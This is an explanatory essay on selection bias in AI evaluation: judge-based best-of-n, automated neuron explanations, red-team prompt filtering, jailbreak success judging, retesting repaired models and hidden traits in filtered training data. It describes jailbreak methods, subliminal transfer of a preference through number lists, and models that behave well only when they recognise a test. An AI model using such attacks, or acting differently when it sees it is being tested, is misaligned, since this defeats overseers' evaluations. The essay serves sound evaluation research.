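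Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can recover some of what ties conceal. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent, though choosing between two answers is easier than choosing from four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The evidence for larger pools is mixed. In an analysis of incomplete comparisons among four answers, recovery rose from 20.7 to 51.3 percent. But when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers, recovery fell from 26.2 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5 on 40. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8 percent is far from its result on 5,000 prompts, so only the direction of its change is very informative.

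Recovery also depends on how different the candidates are. Adding the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test raised recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, even though the judge was no better at ranking the other four.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on candidates that are much harder to tell apart. The candidates are records of AI research agents searching for sources and writing reports. An editing model inserted a single flaw, such as an invented finding, into each copy of a record, and human annotators confirmed the flaw. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score than the flawed copy. The best of 14 judges did so for 45.7 percent of reasoning flaws, 54.5 percent of flaws in using tools and 47.5 percent of flaws in the final report. Because ties count as failures, a figure below 50 percent doesn't mean that the judge preferred the flawed version.

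Accuracy dropped when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed copies at once, and it dropped most for long records of the agent's steps. Some drop is unavoidable, since one high-scoring rival is enough to beat the original. Judging single steps instead of whole records raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws from 37.1 to 55.7 percent. These results are a reason not to trust a judge to find the one sound record among near-copies. They are weaker evidence about whether it can reject records that went badly wrong, which may be where selection gains the most.

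The clearest evidence of a real gain comes from questions with objectively right answers. On 512 math problems with 32 candidate answers each, Landesberg found that selection recovered 30 percent of the possible gain in correctness. The correctness labels had no influence on the choice, so the chosen answers really were right more often than random ones. A pilot tested the most common form of best-of-n, in which one model writes all the candidates. GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers from a Llama model and recovered only 2.2 percent of the possible gain, based on reference scores from GPT-5.2, though the pilot covered only 24 prompts.

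## Explaining neurons from their strongest activations

Researchers who want to explain a feature of a neural network select passages of text, usually the ones that activate it most strongly, much as a judge selects answers in best-of-n selection. An explanation such as "mentions of dogs" implies that the feature will respond to other mentions of dogs and to little else. The top examples can refute the second part of that claim by including passages about other things, but they can't refute the first, because they leave out any mentions of dogs that don't activate the feature.

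### From passages to a score

After a language model writes a short explanation from these passages, another language model usually scores it. In simulation scoring, the second model uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each token (a word or a piece of one) in some test passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real responses. Detection scoring takes less compute, because the model only has to identify which passages activate the feature. Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, and the model has to classify whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

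Language models write these explanations because there are too many for people to write. Many of the features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features at a time. One autoencoder can produce 131,000 features for a single layer. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that explanations based on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were concise and fitted those passages well, but missed much of the other text that activated it. Explanations based on a broader sample covered more of that text, though some were too vague to be useful.

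Top-activating examples show how often the concept is present when the feature is strongly active, but not how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Anyone who relies on the explanation needs to know both, and the two shares can be very different. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, every one of those passages contains a number, and the explanation is "numbers". Every top-activating example fits the explanation, but if one passage in ten contains a number, the feature is active in only 1 percent of the passages that the explanation covers.

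### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron whose meaning seemed to depend on which texts they searched. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia passages that did so were statements that began with a date, and the passages from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing explanation of the neuron.

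To find out how common this was, they assembled sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the sentences that most activated a neuron, those furthest along a random direction in BERT's activation space, or random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 for random directions and 4 of 29 for random sentences. A shared pattern is therefore good evidence that the sentences weren't chosen at random, but it is no evidence that a neuron is special, because the likelihood ratio between a neuron and a random direction is 0.80/0.82, or about 1.

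Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbors and to have something in common. Each text collection also occupies its own region, so each supplies a different set of neighbors.

Two years later, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Over 1,000 explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took a score that high to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". It warned that even these explanations might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only described a correlation. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations using the neuron's responses to them.

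This kind of scoring usually uses a mix of top-activating and random test passages. Paulo and colleagues call this standard practice and acknowledge that it introduces bias. Researchers accept the bias because running a simulation on hundreds of passages for every feature would take a lot of compute.

### "Pet" or "animal"

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron responds only to the first three, so the right explanation is "pet". Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. Intersection over union is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

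| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking only the pictures that activate the neuron measures recall, and "animal" does as well as "pet" on that measure. More pictures of dogs and cats won't separate the two explanations, even if nobody used those pictures to write either one. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using different data for writing and testing explanations, which protects against chance patterns in the first batch. But the picture of the bear, which rules out "animal", will never appear among the neuron's strongest activations.

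Precision has the opposite weakness. "Dog" gets a perfect score because every picture of a dog activates the neuron, even though the explanation misses the cat.

### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for scoring methods. Both tests start with a concept that fits a neuron well and labels marking the inputs that contain it. The missing labels test deletes each label with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. A sound method should give the damaged concept a lower score in both tests. The researchers counted the share of neurons for which the score dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

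They ran the tests on image and language models in eight settings. The table gives the average share of neurons whose score fell, for five of the 18 methods.

| Scoring method | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

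Recall's zero follows from its definition, because covering more inputs can never lower recall. The last row is more informative, because correlation is a good measure unless the researcher oversamples the strongest activations. In the oversampled version, 25 inputs came from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 were random.

The random half rarely exposes an overly broad explanation when the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron responds to 0.2 percent of inputs and the explanation wrongly covers another 0.2 percent. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one of those mistakes is about 5 percent. If both figures were 10 percent, the chance would be about 93 percent. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same dependence on frequency in simulated neurons. At frequencies above 10 percent, every method except recall could detect the added labels. Features from sparse autoencoders are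 usually active on far fewer inputs than that, because their training encourages sparse activation.

Only five of the 18 methods passed both tests. Passing doesn't prove a method is reliable, so the researchers also tried the methods on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They measured how consistently each method ranked correct explanations above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Ordinary correlation averaged 0.88, while correlation computed on top-activating and random inputs averaged 0.66, slightly below recall.

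### Choosing what to label

Calculating a correlation over a whole set of images is expensive because someone has to judge whether the concept is present in each one. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would cost about $600 for a single explanation with three raters per image. A small random sample is cheaper, but it may include no images that contain the concept.

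Their answer is importance sampling, which shows raters some inputs more often than others and then corrects for it. An image with 100 times the usual chance of selection counts for only a hundredth as much. If a is the neuron's activation and c is the concept label, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate is

correlation ≈ average over sampled images of (p/q) × a × c

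where p is the image's chance of selection under even sampling and q is the chance it actually had. Top-and-random sampling also favors strong activations, but it omits the factor p/q, so the extra examples distort the result.

The estimate is most precise when q is proportional to the size of a × c. Since c is unknown until the raters finish, the researchers substituted a guess from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. They also added a small constant so that every image had some chance of selection.

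Suppose the neuron is either on or off, it is on for 1 percent of images, and SigLIP finds the concept in 1 percent of images. With the constant they used, an image with both is about 9,000 times as likely to be chosen as an image with neither, and an image where SigLIP finds the concept but the neuron is off is about 90 times as likely. Images of this last kind, like the bear in the earlier example, could refute an explanation that is too broad. But if SigLIP fails to recognize the concept in some images, a small sample will usually miss those images too.

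This method reached about the same accuracy as even sampling with a thirtieth of the labels. Raters also gave the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time. If a concept is present in 1 percent of images and one rater says an image contains it, the chance that it does is only 6 percent. If three raters independently say so, the chance is about 75 percent. Combining ratings in this way, using Bayes' rule instead of averaging, cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two changes reduced the estimated cost of the researchers' main study from $108,000 to $720. The second saving depends on raters making mistakes independently, so it would be smaller if most of them made the same mistakes, such as labeling the same wolves as dogs.

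### Features that seem to respond to reasoning

Researchers also choose features by comparing two kinds of text. To find features that respond to reasoning, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, recorded each feature's strongest response in every passage of step-by-step solutions and ordinary web text. They kept the 100 features with the largest difference between the two. In the main experiments, the chosen features responded on average 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations more strongly to the reasoning text.

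But people who reason step by step also write "wait", "but" and "let" unusually often. A feature that responds only to these words would pass the comparison, and its strongest activations would all occur in passages of reasoning.

Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted them into ordinary web text. They placed three tokens at the start of a passage, spread them through it or used them to replace random words. They also tried sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. These insertions don't add reasoning to the text, so a feature that tracks reasoning should hardly respond. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning text, between 45 and 90 percent of the chosen features did respond.

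That range includes some weak effects. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations was enough to count if it was statistically significant. Each feature was also classified by whichever insertion method had the strongest effect, which favors higher figures. Still, in 10 of the 14 main experiments, the largest group was features with strong effects, whose response rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

The features that didn't respond to inserted words went through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, proposed what each feature might be detecting and then wrote two kinds of text. The first kind contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning. The second kind paraphrased passages of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature. A text counted against the feature if the response to the first kind exceeded half of the feature's maximum on real reasoning, or if the response to the second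 kind fell below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. It classified none of the 248 features tested as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed.

These examples tested the original claim and showed it to be wrong. It is less clear how good a feature would have to be to pass. A determined search may find an odd passage on which even a useful feature fails, and since none of the 248 features passed, the results don't show how often a genuine one would. The results also cover only single features, and Ma and colleagues point out that a model could represent reasoning across many features.

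They suggest one reason why sparse autoencoders might favor cues over reasoning. Training penalizes the size of each activation, so weak components tend to disappear. In their simplified model, a cue always changes the network's activations in the same direction, while the reasoning, which people can phrase in countless ways, spreads its effect over m other directions. If the average squared size of that effect is b² and the penalty is λ, the autoencoder retains on average at most

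b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

With b = 1 and λ = 0.5, at most 48 percent survives when m is 16 and at most 1.4 percent when m is 100. A strong cue concentrated in one direction loses much less. This is only a possible mechanism, because the model assumes an ideal set of directions and leaves out most of training.

### Good explanations of untrained networks

An explanation can also be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a comparison like the one in the dead salmon argument. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model explained 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations.

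In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scoring method was working, because scores fell nearly to chance in a control where each token received new random numbers every time it appeared. In the ordinary random networks, a token is represented by the same input numbers every time, so a feature can respond reliably to it, and an explanation that names the token will also be correct on new text.

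In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks mostly continued to respond to one or a few. A researcher could detect this difference by measuring how a feature's activation is spread across tokens, but the explanation score doesn't include that measurement. The scores do sometimes reflect training, since they separated trained from random networks better in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues recommend treating the scores as useful but insufficient and routinely comparing them with scores from random networks.

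### Top features in a new draw

Researchers also make a selection when they rank features by explanation score and study the best ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested how stable such rankings are when the pipeline draws new activating examples from the same text. With about 250 features, two unrelated top-ten lists would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and a measure called purity, the overlap between draws was close to this or lower, both in Pythia-160M and in the larger Apertus-8B. Average scores changed little under most conditions, so they did not reveal that the rankings were unstable.

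The winner's curse explains much of this. How much of a feature's lead over the average persists depends on the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, which the study measured with the intraclass correlation. For simulation scores, it was about zero in both models. For detection scores, it was 0.18 in Pythia-160M and 0.07 in Apertus-8B. On average, a feature that scores well above average for detection will therefore keep only about 18 percent of its lead in the next draw in Pythia-160M and 7 percent in Apertus-8B, while one that does so for simulation will keep about none.

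When the researchers kept the examples fixed and reworded the explanations, the intraclass correlation for simulation scores was 0.86 in Pythia-160M and 0.93 in Apertus-8B, so the scoring model's inconsistency was not the main cause of the changes in simulation's rankings. Changing the source of the text also changed the rankings. Simulation's top-ten lists overlapped less than chance even between the Pile and C4, two general text collections. That is harder to explain than a difference between web text and computer code, where a feature may apply to only one of them.

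The study covered one layer in each model and used a single scoring model, so other setups may be more stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends, at a minimum, repeating the evaluation with new draws and reporting how much the rankings change. It suggests relying on a list of top features only if the overlap is at least twice what chance would produce.

### When the strongest activations matter most

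A serious defense of explaining features from strong activations is that weak ones may have little effect on the network's output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen subnetworks to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

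Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's neuron explanation project, argues more broadly in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. The essay examines samples of neurons in Qwen3-32B, taking each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job. It adds that this figure depends heavily on how far one looks into the weak activations, although these usually involve related subjects. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

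A different experiment partly supports this. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave people and language models five passages, four of which activated a feature to a similar degree, and asked which one didn't belong. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. People were right 65 percent of the time on average and 78 percent with the strongest activations. Language models did worse with the weakest activations but still clearly better than chance, so those passages also had something in common, though not always the same thing as the strongest ones. When all five passages activated the feature, four very strongly and one very weakly, a language model picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time. A description based only on the strongest passages could easily miss that difference.

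The defense also covers a much wider range of activations than researchers usually inspect. In a million tokens, 30,000 are above a neuron's 97th percentile. The 100 strongest are only one in 300 of those, and they may not resemble the rest. The results from Tigges and colleagues therefore support sampling throughout that upper range much more than they support explanations based on ten or 100 extreme cases.

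How much weak activations matter also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 percent extra error to 23 open models. The Qwen model had needed to keep about 7.8 percent of the neurons in its chosen subnetworks for each token, while the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent and the largest 21.5 percent. An average over ordinary text can also hide a large effect in rare situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of prompts affects how interpretable neurons appear, which matters because researchers hope to anticipate behavior nobody has seen yet.

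Removing weak activations can show that an explanation needn't cover them, but it doesn't show whether "animal" is too broad. To reject "animal", researchers still need inputs like the bear, which contain an animal but don't activate the neuron even weakly.

Some of the newer tests can supply such inputs. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge using these descriptions could distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, for the same reason that random examples did little to improve the correlation scores. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs, its description is "animals", and 4 percent of random passages mention other animals. With equal numbers of dog passages and random ones, the judge will be right 98 percent of the time.

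In a more demanding test, models used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This could expose a description that is too broad. If a neuron responds only to dogs but is described as responding to animals, a story about bears wouldn't activate it. The test is much less likely to expose a description that is too narrow, because text written from the description leaves out other things that might activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias in evaluations that generate new inputs from an explanation.

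Another option is to look at what a neuron does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the name "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, and a reader of the activating passages might see two unrelated subjects. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time in about 1 percent or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This doesn't contradict the illusion in BERT, because a neuron can still contribute different things on different occasions.

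In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers did select neurons using top-activating passages, along with automated descriptions and estimates of what each neuron adds to the output. They then used the neurons to detect harmful text, a task at which poorly chosen neurons could fail. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

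## Red-team filtering of prompts, models and data

A best-of-n judge keeps the answers that look best, while red-teamers mostly look for failures. They may turn the prompts that made a model misbehave into a test, repair the model until it passes, or remove harmful examples from the next model's training data. But a test made of one model's failures can misrank other models, a retest of known failures reveals little about new ones, and filtered data can pass on a trait that the filter doesn't detect.

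### Prompts that one model fails

Suppose models A and B each fail 20 percent of prompts, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the prompts that A fails, A scores 0 percent on the resulting test and B scores 80 percent, although the two are equally good. A's score is fixed by the selection rule. B's score matches its true success rate, but only because the failures are independent. In general, B's score measures how often B succeeds where A fails, which depends on how similar the two models are.

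The example also includes models C and D. Model C fails 30 percent of prompts, and its failures are independent of A's. Model D, an improved version of A, fails 15 percent, all of them prompts that A also fails.

| Model | Score on 1,000 prompts | Score on the 200 that A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 70% |
| D | 85% | 25% |

D is the best of the four models, yet on the filtered test it finishes far behind C, the worst.

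Keeping prompts that a model handles well has the opposite effect. *JMedEthicBench*, which kept questions that other models had refused, compared the model families used for filtering with three models from other families. It attributed the large difference in safety scores to strong Claude and GPT models, not to the filter. That may be right, but three outside models are too few to settle it.

### Filtering out the easy questions

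Researchers first studied this kind of filtering on ordinary language tests, to remove questions that models could answer from accidental cues. In SNLI, for example, a model has to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, found that the language model RoBERTa got 72 percent right when it saw only the second sentence. Guessing would get about a third right, so the wording of the second sentence must often have given the answer away.

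The AFLite algorithm starts from the features that a language model computes for each question. It repeatedly splits the questions at random, trains simple classifiers on one part and tests them on the rest. It then removes the questions that the classifiers get right most often and repeats the process on what remains. When the features came from RoBERTa, filtering cut RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI from 92.6 to 62.6 percent. Human accuracy fell less, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent. Filtering also made the training set much smaller, but that explains little of RoBERTa's drop, because the model still scored 88.3 percent after training on a random subset of the same size.

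Le Bras and colleagues had good evidence that such tests expose real weaknesses. They trained RoBERTa on a filtered version of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a separate test designed to catch models that rely on superficial overlap between the two sentences in each question. Its accuracy on the three parts of HANS was 94, 46 and 39 percent, compared with 88, 28 and 22 percent after training on all of SNLI, which was three times as large. Nobody had used HANS to choose the training questions, so this result isn't circular. On several other outside tests, the differences were small and went in both directions. Filtering with RoBERTa's features also didn't put RoBERTa at a disadvantage. Its accuracy fell by 30 points when SNLI was filtered, while the accuracy of two weaker models fell by 34 and 37, and the order of the three stayed the same.

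A larger study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), found that the order often changes. It applied AFLite to the test questions of four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the source of features. Filtering with stronger models generally lowered every model's scores. On MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, most models had scored between 80 and 90 percent, but after filtering with one of the strongest, none scored above 45 percent. When scores are that close to each other and to chance, a few answers can change a model's rank.

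Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on questions filtered with its own base model, and none rose, so chance doesn't explain the drops. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool a particular model. In the two rounds written against the large version of RoBERTa, that model scored well below chance. A model that guessed at random would score at chance, so a score well below chance reflects how people chose the questions.

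Filtering also favored questions on which human annotators disagreed, more so when the filtering model was stronger. Some of those questions may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or wrongly labeled. Suppose 2 percent of the labels in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, and a model gives the labeled answer to 95 percent of the correctly labeled questions and to none of the mislabeled ones. It will be marked wrong on 49 correctly labeled questions and 20 mislabeled ones. A test built from those 69 questions would have wrong labels on 29 percent of them.

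### Votes by a panel of models

Newer benchmarks often have a panel of models vote on which questions to keep. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps only tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved. MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) explains that under such rules, a single model's vote matters only when the other votes leave a question exactly at the threshold. The question is then kept only if the model fails it. A model's vote therefore can't raise its own score on the remaining questions, provided the model is scored on the same answers that counted as its votes.

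Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels from stored results. On BigCodeBench, a model lost an average of 4.07 percentage points by voting on a panel of 8 models and 0.39 points on a panel of 96. Under MMLU-Pro's rule, it lost 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64. These penalties are far smaller than the 80 points A lost in the example, where a single model decided everything.

When Li scored the same models on a second version of the BigCodeBench prompts, whose answers had played no part in the vote, about a third of the penalty remained. Most of the penalty therefore came from using those particular answers in the vote, and the rest probably reflects lasting weaknesses. Models outside the panel also scored 0.66 points lower when four of its eight members came from their model family than they did with a panel that had only one member from that family.

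Whether this changes rankings depends mostly on which models one compares. Li studied the original MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro retained, using five of the models from its panel and 70 unrelated systems. Out of 2,775 pairs, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of questions. But most of the changes were among systems that scored close to guessing on the retained questions, and Li could not establish a reversal for any individual pair. Adding 79 systems descended from the panel's models produced 36 established reversals. In every one, the system that fell behind was a descendant of the Llama-2 models, whose family had held four of the eight votes. Those systems were in the position of D in the example. (MMLU-Pro's developers also reviewed the questions after the vote, and Li can't separate the effects of the two steps.)

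### When one judge both picks and counts successful attacks

Red-team tests can also err in judging whether each attack worked. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. One of the researchers had labeled 48 of the responses as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 responses, but only 13 of them were among those 48. Many of the other 45 were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

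By the researcher's labels, only 22 percent of the attacks in a collection chosen with OpenAI's classifier would be successful, though the classifier would flag every response in it again. The classifier from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, flagged 33 responses, 27 of them correctly, so 82 percent of the attacks in a collection chosen with it would be successful. The two classifiers also ranked the models' safety differently. HarmBench's gave attack success rates of 4.4 percent for Llama-2 and 1.9 percent for Llama-3, while OpenAI's gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent. The human labels showed little difference between the models.

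The error grows when testers generate many responses and count the attack as a success if a judge labels any of them harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that sampled 392 responses to each harmful request, had one model pick the worst-looking response, and had a judge decide whether it was harmful. The study reported an 89 percent success rate, compared with 31 percent for a rival attack given only one response per request. If a judge wrongly labels each harmless response harmful with a 1 percent chance, independently, it will mislabel at least one of 392 harmless responses 98 percent of the time.

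The study used separate models to pick and to judge, but both were trained in the same way on similar data. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, using the separate picker lowered the success rate only modestly compared with letting the judge pick. The small drop could mean that both models were accurate or that both made the same mistakes, and telling which requires an outside label.

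Human labels have since suggested that mistakes are common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had called harmful, drawn from five attacks on four models. One of the attacks was a version of best-of-n with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the paper's main example, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people confirmed. For example, if one attack has a reported rate of 90 percent and people confirm 20 percent of its positive verdicts, its corrected rate is 18 percent. An attack with a reported rate of 50 percent and a confirmed share of 60 percent has a higher corrected rate, 30 percent.

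Other automated judges were little help in checking these responses. On output from one Llama model, the judge JailJudge rated a harmful response above a harmless one between 48 and 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack, when guessing would give 50 percent. Judges would score better on ordinary output because it includes obvious refusals, which had already dropped out of this sample. But the low scores are the relevant ones when one judge is used to confirm another's selections.

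*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of these mistakes. The researchers tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. For each of 50 requests to a model called Vicuna, one model chose a response and a classifier judged it. The classifier counted 40 successes. When the researchers read the chosen responses, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, so at least 21 of the 40 successes were translations. A third judge, whose criteria also included how specific and convincing a response was, counted three successes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that chooses the response.

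Using a different judge for the final count is sensible, but both judges can still err in the same direction. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests protection for AI agents, used one judge to build its test set and another for the final evaluation. Human auditors agreed with the first judge 94 percent of the time and with the second 98 percent. Every disagreement they found was a failed attack that a judge had counted as a success.

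### Retesting a repaired model

Suppose red-teamers find 200 prompts that make a model misbehave, and developers train the model until none of them does. The retest shows 0 failures in 200, but the developers would have kept training if it had shown any. Removing the underlying cause would produce this result, but so would merely teaching the model to refuse those 200 prompts. As with any check used in training, the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1.

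Fresh prompts, drawn at random, can tell the two repairs apart. If the model fails a share p of all prompts, the chance that it passes n random ones without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 0 failures in 300 fresh prompts, the developers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations, for instance, can't rule out a risk of 5 percent.

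If the model failed 5 percent of prompts before the repair and still fails 5 percent of new ones, it has about one chance in five million of passing 300 new prompts without a failure. A thorough repair that lowers the rate to 0.5 percent will produce a clean result only 22 percent of the time. A clean result is strong evidence that the repair was not superficial, but even a well-repaired model will usually fail at least once. A single failure needn't alarm developers, since one failure in 300 still puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.6 percent.

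The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for weaknesses. It also counts only failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of all failures, the true limit is 2 percent.

Finding no failures with one response per request does not rule out failures over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one response per request, none of their three evaluation procedures found a failure. When they collected 100 responses to each request with the same randomness setting, their strictest procedure found at least one failure for half of the requests. Some of these may be false positives, given the number of responses evaluated. But the two results are compatible, because 0 failures in 50 only limits the failure rate per response to about 6 percent. Even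 at 1 percent, a request would produce at least one failure in 100 attempts 63 percent of the time. A single retest of repaired prompts can also miss rare failures. If each of the 200 prompts still failed once in 500 attempts, the retest would find no failures 67 percent of the time.

To interpret a clean result, readers also need to know which tests the developers used in training. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training, and how training related to its honeypot evaluation, which gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. A test built after training can't have been a training target, so a good result can't come from learning those particular cases, though it could still come from learning similar ones.

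The update warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It tells readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for the 3/n rule, which treats the test prompts as a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could pass 300 or even 3,000 fresh prompts and still misbehave with users.

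### Data that passes the filter

Developers also filter training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pick up another model's preferences from data that never mentioned them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several open models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favorite animal was, 100 times each.

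Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and in 50.4 percent after training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. The filter had worked as intended, since no reply in the training data mentioned a wolf. But number lists from a teacher with no favorite animal would have passed just as easily, so passing was no evidence that the data were free of the preference.

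Whether the preference appeared depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned wolves. The training settings were the same throughout.

| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
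| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named wolves almost every time under that prompt and almost never under the Qwen prompt. A developer who tested the student only under the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the data were harmless.

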